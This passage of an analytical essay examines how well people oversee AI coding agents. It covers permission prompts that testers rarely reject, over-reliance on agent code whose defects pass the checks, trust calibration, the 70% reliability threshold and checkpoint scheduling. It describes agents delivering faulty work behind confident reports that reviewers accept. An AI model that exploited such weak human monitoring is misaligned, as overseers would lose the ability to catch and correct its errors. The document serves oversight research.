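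The artificial setting is harder to correct for. Some testers may have approved a command to delete a database because it belonged to an experiment and deleting it would harm nobody. Developers have more to lose in their own projects, which should make them more careful. But dangerous commands are probably much rarer there than one per session, and the prevalence effect should make developers more likely to miss them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that readers' performance in medical imaging experiments does not reflect their performance in clinical practice. Likewise, 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers catch at work.

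Anthropic's interest in replacing manual approval is a good reason to want the full data and to have someone else repeat the study, though it is not evidence that the numbers are wrong. The study compared auto mode with typical clicking, not with careful reading. Anthropic wrote in an earlier post that auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement still recommends that people review such changes themselves. This advice rests on the assumption that people do much better than 13.6% when they try, which the experiment did not test.

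### Fatigue, habituation or a reasonable choice

If testers did miss more as they went on, three processes could explain it. In a vigilance decrement, a person detects less because they have been watching for a long time. In habituation, a person responds less to something because it keeps repeating. In rational neglect, a person decides that checking isn't worth the effort because they so rarely find anything.

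Habituation is a plausible cause of missed dangerous commands because they appear in the same prompt box as harmless ones. Klein and Feltmate mention a 1970s proposal by the psychologist Michael Posner that rapid repetition of events makes people process a signal less efficiently if it resembles those events. Permission prompts may also encourage a habit because a developer misses a dangerous command by pressing the usual key, whereas participants in Mackworth's clock test missed a signal by doing nothing. In this respect, the prompts resemble experiments where people respond to every digit except one. Klein and Feltmate cite a recent conclusion that errors in this kind of task are associated with a readiness to respond too freely.

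The idea of rational neglect is also old in this field. In 1963 Jerison and Pickett suggested that performance depended on the observer's decisions about whether to attend to the display at all. If it takes ten seconds to read a prompt properly and one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, finding one harmful command takes about 28 hours of reading. A developer who could repair the damage in an afternoon might sensibly stop reading. That choice is harder to defend if the damage falls on somebody else, such as customers whose records the command would expose.

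The three explanations make different predictions, although the boundaries between them are not sharp.

| Change to the experiment | Vigilance decrement | Habituation | Rational neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same number of prompts over a longer session** | More misses | No more misses, perhaps fewer | Little change |
| **Half-hour break** | Strong recovery | Some recovery | No recovery |
| **New appearance for the prompts** | Brief recovery at most | Recovery | No recovery |
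| **Large reward for catching a dangerous command** | Limited recovery | Limited recovery | Strong recovery |

Anthropic's figures cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations because they give the number of prompts but not the elapsed time. Fifty prompts might take twenty minutes or three hours. The figures therefore neither support nor contradict a half-hour limit for people who supervise agents.

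A useful experiment would vary the number of prompts and the length of the session separately, and place the dangerous command at random. It would also record how long each prompt stayed on the screen. A tester who approves a long command in half a second has not read it, but one who takes ten seconds has probably tried and failed to see the danger. Both approvals count as misses in Anthropic's results, but a clearer explanation of the command could help only the second tester.

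The experiment should include breaks, rewards and a redesigned prompt for some testers, because each is also a possible remedy. Scheduling breaks will achieve little if developers ignore prompts because they expect the commands to be harmless. Asking for approval less often, and only for commands with a serious chance of doing damage, should help under any of the three explanations. People would have less to watch, less repetition and a better reason to read the remaining prompts.

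## Trust and the acceptance of faulty work

The more often an agent makes mistakes, the more carefully a developer should read its prompts and finished work. Developers rarely know how often that is, so they rely on how much they trust the agent. Automation researchers have long studied whether people's trust in a machine matches what it can do, and what people accept from it when they trust it too much.

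### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that a machine or person acting on someone's behalf will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust matters most when a machine is too complex to understand fully and does too much for a person to watch directly. A developer who returns from a meeting to find that an AI agent has changed nine files is in that position.

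People can trust automation too much and rely on it when they shouldn't, which researchers call misuse, or trust it too little and reject it when it would help, which they call disuse. Lee and See describe a case of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In the other case, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

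Lee and See use the word *calibration* for the match between trust and capability. If an agent gets 80% of its jobs right and the developer expects about 80%, the developer's trust is well calibrated. They also define *resolution*, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. If one agent is right 95% of the time and another 60%, a developer who expects 85% from both has poor resolution. Their third term, *specificity*, is how closely trust is tied to particular functions. A developer with high specificity might trust the shop's agent to reword product descriptions but not to change the payment code.

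### Attitude and behaviour

In Lee and See's account, a person's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, trust shapes what they intend to do, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, meaning how much people used the automation or acted on its advice. The average correlation across people was "quite low", so those who trusted the automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. If a company's survey found that developers trusted an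 agent far more after an update, the change in what they accept would probably be smaller.

One reason for the weak link may be that people compare the machine with themselves. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) ran experiments in which participants managed a simulated warehouse or looked for hostile ships, with the option of using automation. They used it more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. If two developers trust an agent equally, the one who has never seen the payment code is probably more likely to let the agent edit it than the one who wrote it.

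### Two kinds of wrong decision

Since trust ratings are a poor guide to behaviour, it is better to measure what people accept. Two probabilities are enough for a simple accept-or-reject decision:

over-reliance = P(accept | wrong)

under-reliance = P(reject | right)

Over-reliance is the share of wrong results that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right results that the person rejects. The overall acceptance rate doesn't measure either one. Suppose an agent produces 100 results, of which 90 are right. A perfect reviewer accepts 90. A reviewer who rejects ten at random also accepts 90, but on average rejects nine good results and accepts nine of the ten bad ones. That reviewer's over-reliance is 90% and under-reliance is 10%, and only 82 of the 100 decisions are correct, compared with 90 if the reviewer had accepted everything. Patton cites several studies in which people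 rejected so much good advice that they and the automation together were less accurate than the automation alone.

In signal detection terms, over-reliance is the miss rate (how often a reviewer accepts faulty work), and under-reliance is the false-alarm rate (how often a reviewer rejects sound work). A reviewer who requires stronger evidence before calling work faulty will therefore accept faulty work more often and reject sound work less often.

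### The founding experiments

Two experiments established most of what researchers now mean by complacency and automation bias. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people perform several flight-simulation tasks at once while automation monitored the engine gauges. The participants missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid did not flag (errors of omission) and followed its wrong advice although their other instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). Participants without the aid did better in those situations.

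Variation in reliability can keep supervisors alert only if they notice it. In the 1993 study, anyone who looked at the right gauge could see the fault, but an LLM agent's bad work may look the same as its good work. The reliability of LLM agents varies a great deal, but it could seem constant to a supervisor who doesn't notice the defects, so the 1993 result may not mean that these supervisors will stay alert.

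The distinction between errors of omission and commission is also harder to apply. When an agent reports that it has fixed the double charges but the fix is faulty, a developer who accepts it both follows wrong advice (commission) and misses an error that the agent did not flag (omission).

### A test with a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) measured over-reliance on a coding agent directly. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they had checked a system's work at first but later decided it could be left alone. Another had become careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

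The main experiment had 36 participants, aged 19 to 35 and mostly of intermediate ability in the programming language Python. Each used an agent to write six short functions for a fictional gym's software, in two rounds of three. Every round contained one task under each of three conditions:

- **No defect**: the agent's code was correct and passed the automatic checks.
- **Silent defect**: the code was wrong but passed the checks.
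- **Visible failure**: the code was wrong and failed the checks, with a comment that pointed to the problem.

Participants had to pass the checks before moving on. The researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee a correct solution. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's total. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

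Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%) and accepted the other 43, an over-reliance rate of 61%. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, far fewer testers, 13.6%, rejected a dangerous command, but those prompts interrupted their work, whereas evaluating the code was part of the job here.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence fell only from 4.50 in the easiest task, where participants caught 75% of the defects, to 4.08 in the hardest, where they caught 8%. This resembles what Lee and See call poor resolution, although the participants were rating their final solution and not the agent.

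Complacency, meaning too little checking, explains only part of the result. The paper's counts let us trace where each of the 43 misses arose.

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
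| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In the largest group, participants typically reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. These checks could not reveal the defect, but doing them may have made participants feel confident. Older measures of complacency fit this behavior poorly. In a control room, an operator who looks at the gauge has more or less checked it, so researchers can count glances. In the coding experiment, eye movements did not reliably distinguish caught defects from missed ones. Participants who caught a defect spent more of their time not typing (62%, against 43% for misses), presumably because they were reading or thinking, so a manager who measured oversight by activity would rate them lower.

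Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 where they missed it. The longer figure includes the time they spent fixing the defect, so the difference does not by itself show that reviewers should take more time.

When comparing two tasks done by the same person, self-rated thoroughness was more informative than confidence. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught it. The ratings were of little use for comparing different people. This may help explain the weak correlation between trust and dependence across people, since people can use the same scale differently. However, participants gave these ratings at the end of each task, and finding a bug probably makes people feel they were thorough.

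After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. Participants resolved 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checks about as often (92% and 91% of tasks) but recognised the defect more often. Practice may account for some of the gain, and so may the feedback, although one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Developers at work have less reason to suspect one, and they don't get a list of the defects they missed the day before.

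### Does a failure make people check again?

People become complacent and check less because the machine keeps working, so seeing it fail should make them start checking again. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 experiment in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed humans. Dissanayake and colleagues designed the visible failures in their study partly to test whether people react the same way to agents, and how long the reaction lasts.

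When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct task came between the two, they resolved only 1 of 11 (9.1%). If that difference is real, a single success was enough to undo the effect of the failure. An analysis that accounted for repeated measurements on the same people gave p = 0.046, and the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

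But the groups were very small. Twelve participants produced the 24 cases and six produced the 11. Even if every case is treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from 29% to 71% for the first group and from below 1% to 41% for the second. Together the two groups resolved 13 of 35 defects, or 37%, which doesn't quite match the 40% that Dissanayake and colleagues give for silent defects that came after a visible failure. They may have grouped the cases differently, but one more catch in the smaller group would double its rate to 18%.

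The result is also hard to explain as fading vigilance. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure resolved 39% of silent defects. If a failure makes people more careful and the effect then wears off, their performance should return to about 39%, not fall to 9%. A success straight after a failure may be especially reassuring, but it seems more likely that the low figure is partly due to chance. The gain directly after a failure, from 39% to 50%, is also small enough to be due to chance in samples of this size.

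So the direction of the older expectation may well carry over to agents, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and it doesn't justify a rule such as "double-check the next job after every failure". A proper test of how long the effect lasts would need a larger group of programmers and would randomly assign the number of correct tasks after each failure.

### Accepting an AI's suggestions

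Beck and colleagues' own experiment, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites as evidence on how people oversee AI, had a much larger sample and a simpler task. They recruited 2,784 people in the US through a crowdworking site and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared these figures by hand so that they could control the errors.

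Over-reliance depended heavily on the type of error. Participants accepted 18% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 23% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They accepted 69% when spotting the error required an understanding of the reporting rules. Missing knowledge also caused under-reliance. One correct figure looked wrong to people who did not know how companies account for purchased electricity, and 79% rejected it. A single rate of over-reliance on AI would hide both the differences between error types and the under-reliance.

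The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no measurable difference to how they judged the remaining seven. The result does not necessarily contradict the idea that seeing a machine fail makes people check it more, because participants do not seem to have received feedback on their answers, and those who missed the early errors had no failure to react to. In the coding experiment, the visible failures were impossible to overlook. The two results are compatible if only failures that people notice affect their checking, in which case silent defects would not lead people to check more.

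Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions, and the researchers warn that the extra work reduced engagement. But they also rejected fewer right suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to reject anything without making them worse at telling right from wrong. The warning still matters where missed errors have serious consequences. A coding tool that requires a written reason for every rejection but only one keystroke for approval will probably let more faulty work through.

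A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. The average participant could expect to earn about seven pence from it, so this result is weak evidence on whether larger stakes would make people more careful.

Beck and colleagues consider attitudes their most important result. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This result can be consistent with the low correlation that Patton and Wickens found, because a sample this large can detect a weak relationship. Attitudes were the strongest of several weak predictors, and a general liking for AI is not the same as trust in one tool. Attitudes were also not randomly assigned, so something associated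 with them may have caused the difference. An employer who picked sceptics to review an agent's work might get better reviews, but this study is weak evidence for doing so.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show that the suggestions made people perform worse. Its participants also did not direct an agent or repair any work. Even so, it is better evidence than the smaller coding study about people's acceptance of individual claims, and an agent's final report often consists of such claims.

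### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Neither experiment followed people as they got used to an agent over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer, with data from people who began using Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

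The automatic approvals look like the complacency found in 1993, in which people stop checking after a long run of good performance. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy. On this view, new users inspect each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong.

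The rise in interruptions counts against the idea that experienced users have simply stopped paying attention. But it is weaker evidence of good monitoring than it looks, because users who no longer get permission prompts can object only by interrupting. If people interrupted 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they approve none, a rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% of turns would raise interruptions from 5% to 9% without anyone becoming more watchful. This example assumes a large gap between the two modes, so the shift to automatic approval is probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic could check by publishing the interruption rate for each mode.

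Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than catching mistakes. Anthropic used a language model to classify interruptions and found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these shares hold for experienced users, such users interrupt to add context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

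The figures are also doubtful evidence that individual people changed. To reach 750 sessions in the five months before Anthropic published, a user had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, while people who distrusted the agent may have given up after a few sessions. Anthropic mentions that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise may reflect people gradually discovering the automatic setting. According to Anthropic, by August 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts altogether or told the product to stop asking about shell commands.

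Other figures in the February post give mixed evidence on whether users' trust is well calibrated. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users with well-calibrated trust should intervene less as an agent improves. But in a sample of customers' agents, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex. Calibrated trust would normally lead users to supervise harder work more closely. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but neither would make the reduced supervision safe.

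Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in. In the coding experiment, better Python programmers resolved more silent defects, but people who had used agents more did not. With 36 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that using agents teaches people to catch the agents' errors.

Users clearly move from approving actions to interrupting them, but Anthropic reports neither the error rate nor the share of errors that users accepted, so we don't know how much faulty work gets through. A fair test would give new and experienced users the same mix of correct and wrong results, then compare how often each group accepts wrong ones (over-reliance) and rejects correct ones (under-reliance).

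### Why trust in agents is hard to calibrate

Calibration assumes that a machine has a single reliability for trust to match, but an agent's reliability varies by task. Suppose the shop's agent is right on 98% of text edits and 60% of changes to the payment code. If nine out of ten jobs are text edits and the rest are payment changes, its overall reliability is about 94%. A developer who expects 94% on every job is well calibrated on average, but expects six faulty payment changes in a hundred when there will be 40. In Lee and See's terms, this developer's trust lacks specificity.

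Most developers don't get enough experience to learn a separate error rate for each kind of work. After 20 changes to payment code without a fault, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The next model update may change the rate before the developer has seen another 20.

Silent defects can also lead people to overestimate an agent's reliability. Suppose an agent gets 20% of its jobs wrong and the developer catches 39% of the errors, the rate in the coding experiment. The developer then sees about eight failures in 100 jobs and concludes that the agent is right 92% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. If the developer then checks less and catches only a fifth of the errors, the visible failures drop to four in 100 and trust rises again, though the agent has not improved. An employer could slow this process by tracing defects found later to the person who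 approved the work, but some defects will never be found.

The agent's wording can also affect trust. Lee and See describe research in which software that told users they should "definitely" do something appealed more to people with dominant personalities, while more tentative software appealed more to submissive ones. Wording therefore influenced acceptance independently of accuracy. That research is decades old and used much simpler programs, so it can at most suggest the direction of the effect. Language models should make the problem worse, because they can produce an assured, well-organised account of almost any work, even if it is faulty. Neither the coding study nor the annotation study isolated the effect of fluent text. A researcher could test it by giving developers the same faulty code, with an assured report for some and a hesitant one for others. The test would also need correct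 code with both kinds of report, since a hesitant tone might just make people reject everything more often.

An agent could also use language to help people judge which parts of its work to trust, for instance by reporting that it had tested ordinary charges but not refunds. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should explain what a passing check establishes and which requirements it leaves untested. Such explanations may not help much, since the redesigned Magentic-UI interface did not reduce the number of wrong results that people accepted.

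## When to check, interrupt or take over

A developer with well-calibrated trust in an agent can estimate accurately how often it goes wrong, but still has to decide which of its actions to check. That decision also depends on how much harm an error would do, how likely the developer is to spot it, and how long the check takes.

### What a check is worth

Let p be the chance that an action is faulty, L the loss if the fault goes through, d the chance that a check finds it, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the average loss is pL. With one, the developer pays c and still loses L whenever the check misses a fault, which comes to c + p(1 − d)L on average. The check is worthwhile if this second amount is smaller, which simplifies to:

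p·d·L > c

Suppose the shop's agent asks to run a command on the order database. Fixing the damage from a harmful command would cost $5,000, and reading the command properly takes two minutes, or $2 of the developer's time. If reading always reveals the harm, the check is worth making when p is above 2/5,000, or 0.04% (one command in 2,500). If reading reveals the harm only 13.6% of the time, as in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the threshold rises to 2/(0.136 × 5,000), or about 0.29% (one in 340). But the testers may have spent much less than two minutes on each command, and a five-second glance costs about eight cents, so c and d must come from the same kind of check.

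The worse people are at finding faults, the less often it is worth having them check, and the stronger the case for safeguards that don't depend on them. If p is 0.2%, an unchecked command costs $10 on average. A two-minute check that finds 13.6% of the harmful ones saves $1.36, which is less than the developer's time is worth, so the developer should skip it, and the $10 risk remains. An automatic reviewer that blocks 89% of harmful commands, as Anthropic's did in the same test, would save $8.90. A backup that cut the repair bill to $500 would save $9.

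The rule simplifies by assuming that finding a fault prevents the whole loss and that the developer never rejects good work by mistake. It also relies on averages, which are a poor guide if a single loss could put the developer out of business.

The same comparison applies to interrupting an agent, except that L is only the loss that stopping now would avoid. If the agent is editing files that the developer will review in ten minutes anyway, stopping it now saves at most ten minutes of work. If it is about to email every customer, stopping it now could avoid the whole loss. A developer who thinks there is a 5% chance that something is wrong could reasonably let the agent continue in the first case and stop it in the second.

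After finding a fault, the developer can take over or ask the agent to try again. The earlier break-even rule for using a machine also applies to this choice. If requesting and checking a second attempt takes ten minutes, and repairing the fault by hand takes an hour, asking again saves time on average if it has more than a one-in-six chance of working. That chance probably falls with each failure, so a developer who always asks once more will often take over too late.

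### How much evidence to require

A check often leaves the developer with a suspicion, and the developer must still decide whether it is strong enough to reject the command. In signal detection theory, the strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the evidence is if the command is dangerous than if it is harmless. The best policy is to reject the command when this ratio exceeds:

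β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)/(value of hit + cost of miss)]

A "correct rejection" here means approving a harmless command, because the developer rejects the idea that there is a fault. A "hit" means stopping a dangerous one. The first bracket gives the odds that a command is harmless, before anyone looks at it. The second compares the stakes when the command is harmless with the stakes when it is dangerous.

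If 1% of commands are dangerous, and stopping a dangerous command matters as much as approving a harmless one, β* is 99. Suppose commands that delete a folder are 30 times as common among dangerous commands as among harmless ones. Such a command then has a 30/(30 + 99), or 23%, chance of being dangerous, and the developer should approve it. If stopping a dangerous command matters 100 times as much, β* falls to 0.99 and the developer should reject it.

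With the best cut-off for equal stakes, a developer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 would catch only about 10% of dangerous commands and reject about one harmless command in 2,000, assuming normal curves. With the best cut-off for the higher stakes, the same developer would catch 84% of dangerous commands and reject 16% of harmless ones. A low catch rate can therefore result from carelessness, or from the best policy for someone who loses as much from a needless rejection as from a missed danger.

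Higher stakes justify a lower cut-off for rejecting commands, but they don't make people better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. The testers in Anthropic's study had an estimated d′ of about 0.8. With β* at 0.99, someone with that sensitivity would catch 66% of dangerous commands but would also reject 35% of harmless ones. Few developers would tolerate that for long.

### A person or a machine

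Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human Versus Automation in Responding to Failures*, used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should respond to a failure. Their method requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. In terms of β*, the machine is the better choice if:

machine's hit rate − person's hit rate > β* × (machine's false-alarm rate − person's false-alarm rate)

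In Anthropic's test, the automatic reviewer's hit rate was about 75 percentage points higher than the testers'. If one command in 100 is dangerous and a mistake on a dangerous command matters 100 times as much as one on a harmless command, β* is 0.99, and the reviewer is better even if it wrongly blocks far more harmless commands than the testers do. If only one command in 10,000 is dangerous and the stakes are the same, β* is about 100, and the reviewer is better only if its false-alarm rate is less than about 0.75 percentage points above the testers'. When danger is rare, hit rates alone are therefore not enough to decide who should review commands.

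A company can also have people check the commands that the reviewer allows, but the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. With the figures above, a two-minute human check of each allowed command would be worthwhile only if at least about one in 15 of the commands sent to the reviewer was dangerous.

The method is arithmetic, so it should apply to AI agents too, but someone has to measure the rates for the particular agent, reviewer and kind of work.

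### The 70% figure

A diagnostic aid tells a person whether something is present, such as a fault in an engine or a weapon in a suitcase, and the person decides what to do. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) concluded that aids less than about 70% reliable are worse than none. This well-known threshold appears to offer a shortcut for deciding when to check.

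Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. (The comparisons came from 16 studies according to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, but 20 according to Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*.) The participants could see all the information the aid used, and they knew it made mistakes. A comparison generally scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to these scores, which crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). Reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in the scores.

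These scores, like the rankings in the meta-analysis of the lumberjack effect, do not measure the size of a difference, so Rein and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis with effect sizes. They dropped seven studies, mostly because these lacked a suitable comparison with unaided work, and added three others. Across the resulting 12 studies, the line crossed zero at 65%, close to the original figure. But the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the data are compatible with a cut-off below 50%, where the aid is wrong more often than right.

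Even this estimate rests on a narrow set of studies. Only two of the 12 found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from one research group and used similar flight tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that the other ten contain no crossover point. In their data, all eight comparisons below 67% reliability also came from those two studies, in which participants did several tasks at once, so we can't tell from them whether such an unreliable aid would harm someone with only one task. One of the two studies also tested an aid that was 80% reliable, and the estimated effects were still slightly negative, though not statistically significant. In a visual search task, by contrast, an aid that was 67% reliable helped a great deal.

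The type of error also mattered, and a single reliability figure doesn't show it. One of the flight studies included two aids that were both right 60% of the time. The first caught every fault but raised many false alarms, and people did more than two standard deviations worse with it than without it. The second raised no false alarms but caught only 20% of the faults. With it, people did one standard deviation worse on one measure and slightly better on another.

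In these analyses, "reliability" means the percentage of cases the aid gets right, including those in which nothing was wrong and it raised no alarm. This percentage depends heavily on how common faults are. Schuler gives an example of an aid that catches 80% of faults and raises no alarm in 60% of sound cases. The table compares its reliability with that of an aid that never raises an alarm.

| | Faults in 40% of cases | Faults in 1% of cases |
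|---|---|---|
| **Schuler's example** | 68% | 60% |
| **An aid that never raises an alarm** | 60% | 99% |

When faults are rare, the useless aid's accuracy is far above the 70% cut-off and the useful one's is below it. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer than one in 100, so an automatic reviewer for coding agents could be over 99% accurate by approving every command.

Rein and colleagues ran into a related problem when they applied their cut-off to the software that warns US air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Most pairs of aircraft never come close to each other, and the software gets nearly all of those right. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when the researchers counted many of these pairs and below it when they counted none, so whether the software passed depended on which non-events they included. They concluded that controllers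 would have to help decide which non-events mattered.

Despite these doubts, people still use a cut-off. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) cited a threshold of 75% for aids that detect conflicts between aircraft, and put the aids themselves at 70% to 80%. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, it would be hard to establish that an aid in that range was above the threshold.

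A crossover point also depends on how people use the aid. In an experiment by McCarley (2020), participants had a fairly accurate aid (d′ = 3) that also reported how certain it was. It would be right about 93% of the time if half the cases were signals and it favoured neither answer. Participants gained so little from it that they performed close to the level predicted by the least efficient strategy McCarley considered for combining their judgement with the aid's. People who learned to use such an aid better would presumably benefit from it at a lower reliability.

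### One number for many tasks

The 70% figure is almost meaningless for an agent that does many kinds of work. An agent that writes code does the job itself, whereas a diagnostic aid reports whether something is wrong. How reliable the agent must be to save time depends on how long its work takes to check. In the earlier example, the break-even point was 25% for the maintenance schedule and 75% for the unfamiliar code.

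It is also unclear which success rate to compare with the cut-off. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step job without an error only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so it is well above the cut-off if a manager counts steps but well below it if the manager counts jobs. Averaging over different kinds of job causes a similar problem, because an agent that is right 94% of the time overall may still get four in ten payment changes wrong.

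Even with a separate reliability figure for each kind of work, a developer needs to know what an error would cost before deciding what to check. Suppose a check costs $2 and always finds the error. If an agent is right 99.9% of the time and an error costs $5,000, a check prevents an average loss of $5, so it is worth making. If the agent is right only 60% of the time but an error costs $4, a check prevents an average loss of just $1.60, so it is not worth making. A developer who checked only work with reliability below 70% would get both decisions wrong.

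The direction of the older finding, that less reliable aids help less, is more useful, and people seem to know it. Schuler combined 22 studies in which participants did two tasks at once, with an imperfect aid for one of them. The more often the aid's alarms were genuine, the more often people followed it without checking the underlying information. They also checked more when the aid's silence was a less reliable sign that all was well. Only a handful of the studies measured checking, so the strength of the effect is uncertain.

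In Schuler's experiment, participants learned from feedback after each trial, and their behaviour moved towards a calculated optimum, but developers get no such feedback on silent defects.

### How often an agent should ask

The rule for a single check does not establish when to check during a long job. Zhou, Roy and colleagues developed a model for this in *When Should Users Check?* (2025; presented at the CHI conference in 2026). They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks like booking travel and filling a shopping cart. Participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

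The model adds up the expected time spent confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing work. Each step has its own chance of success, and once one goes wrong, every later result is wrong too. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the job to find the checkpoints that minimise the total time.

A simplified case shows the trade-off. In one of their tasks, the agent took eight steps of 20 seconds each and got each step right 87.5% of the time. The chance of an error in the first four steps is about 41%. Finding that error halfway through saves the 80 seconds the agent would have wasted on the last four steps. A check at the midpoint therefore saves 33 seconds on average, plus some time on diagnosis, and is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If the agent got each step right 99% of the time, the saving would be only about three seconds. This calculation applies the p·d·L rule,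 with the loss and the checking time both in seconds and d equal to 1.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants averaged 229 seconds per task with the model's checkpoints, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end, a reduction of 13.54%. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, made almost no difference when it came in the middle, and increased the time by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

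This is good evidence that some checks along the way can work better than a single check at the end, at least for agents that often fail. Under the model's success rates, the agent would finish only about a third of its tasks without an error, and six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. Checks along the way would save less time with a more reliable agent. Zhou and colleagues compared other schedules only in simulations. Participants did not try a simpler one, such as a check after every fourth step, so the test does not establish how much of the benefit came from the model's choice of checkpoints.

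How the model counts time matters more for developers. Participants spent about 78% of the average task time sitting through the agent's work. A developer who does something else during that time loses little when the agent repeats a few steps, but loses time switching back at every checkpoint. The best schedule for that developer probably has fewer checks than the model recommends.

The model also assumes that people recognise every error they are shown. In the initial study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. In the cooking game, some players expected the agent to correct its mistake later. A missed error in this model wastes time and also misdirects the search for its cause. The model treats everything before an approved checkpoint as correct, so when the result turns out to be wrong, the developer starts looking after the faulty step.

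The model counts only time, so it gives no special weight to an action that nobody can undo. Under this model, an agent might delete customer records without asking if the deletion took two seconds and was likely to be right. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the calculation, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Participants also wanted more checks on important work, but fewer on tasks that seemed easy. Many of them considered the shopping task trivial, although agents often failed at it. A schedule based on how difficult users thought tasks were would have left out some of the checks they needed.

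### Approving a consequence

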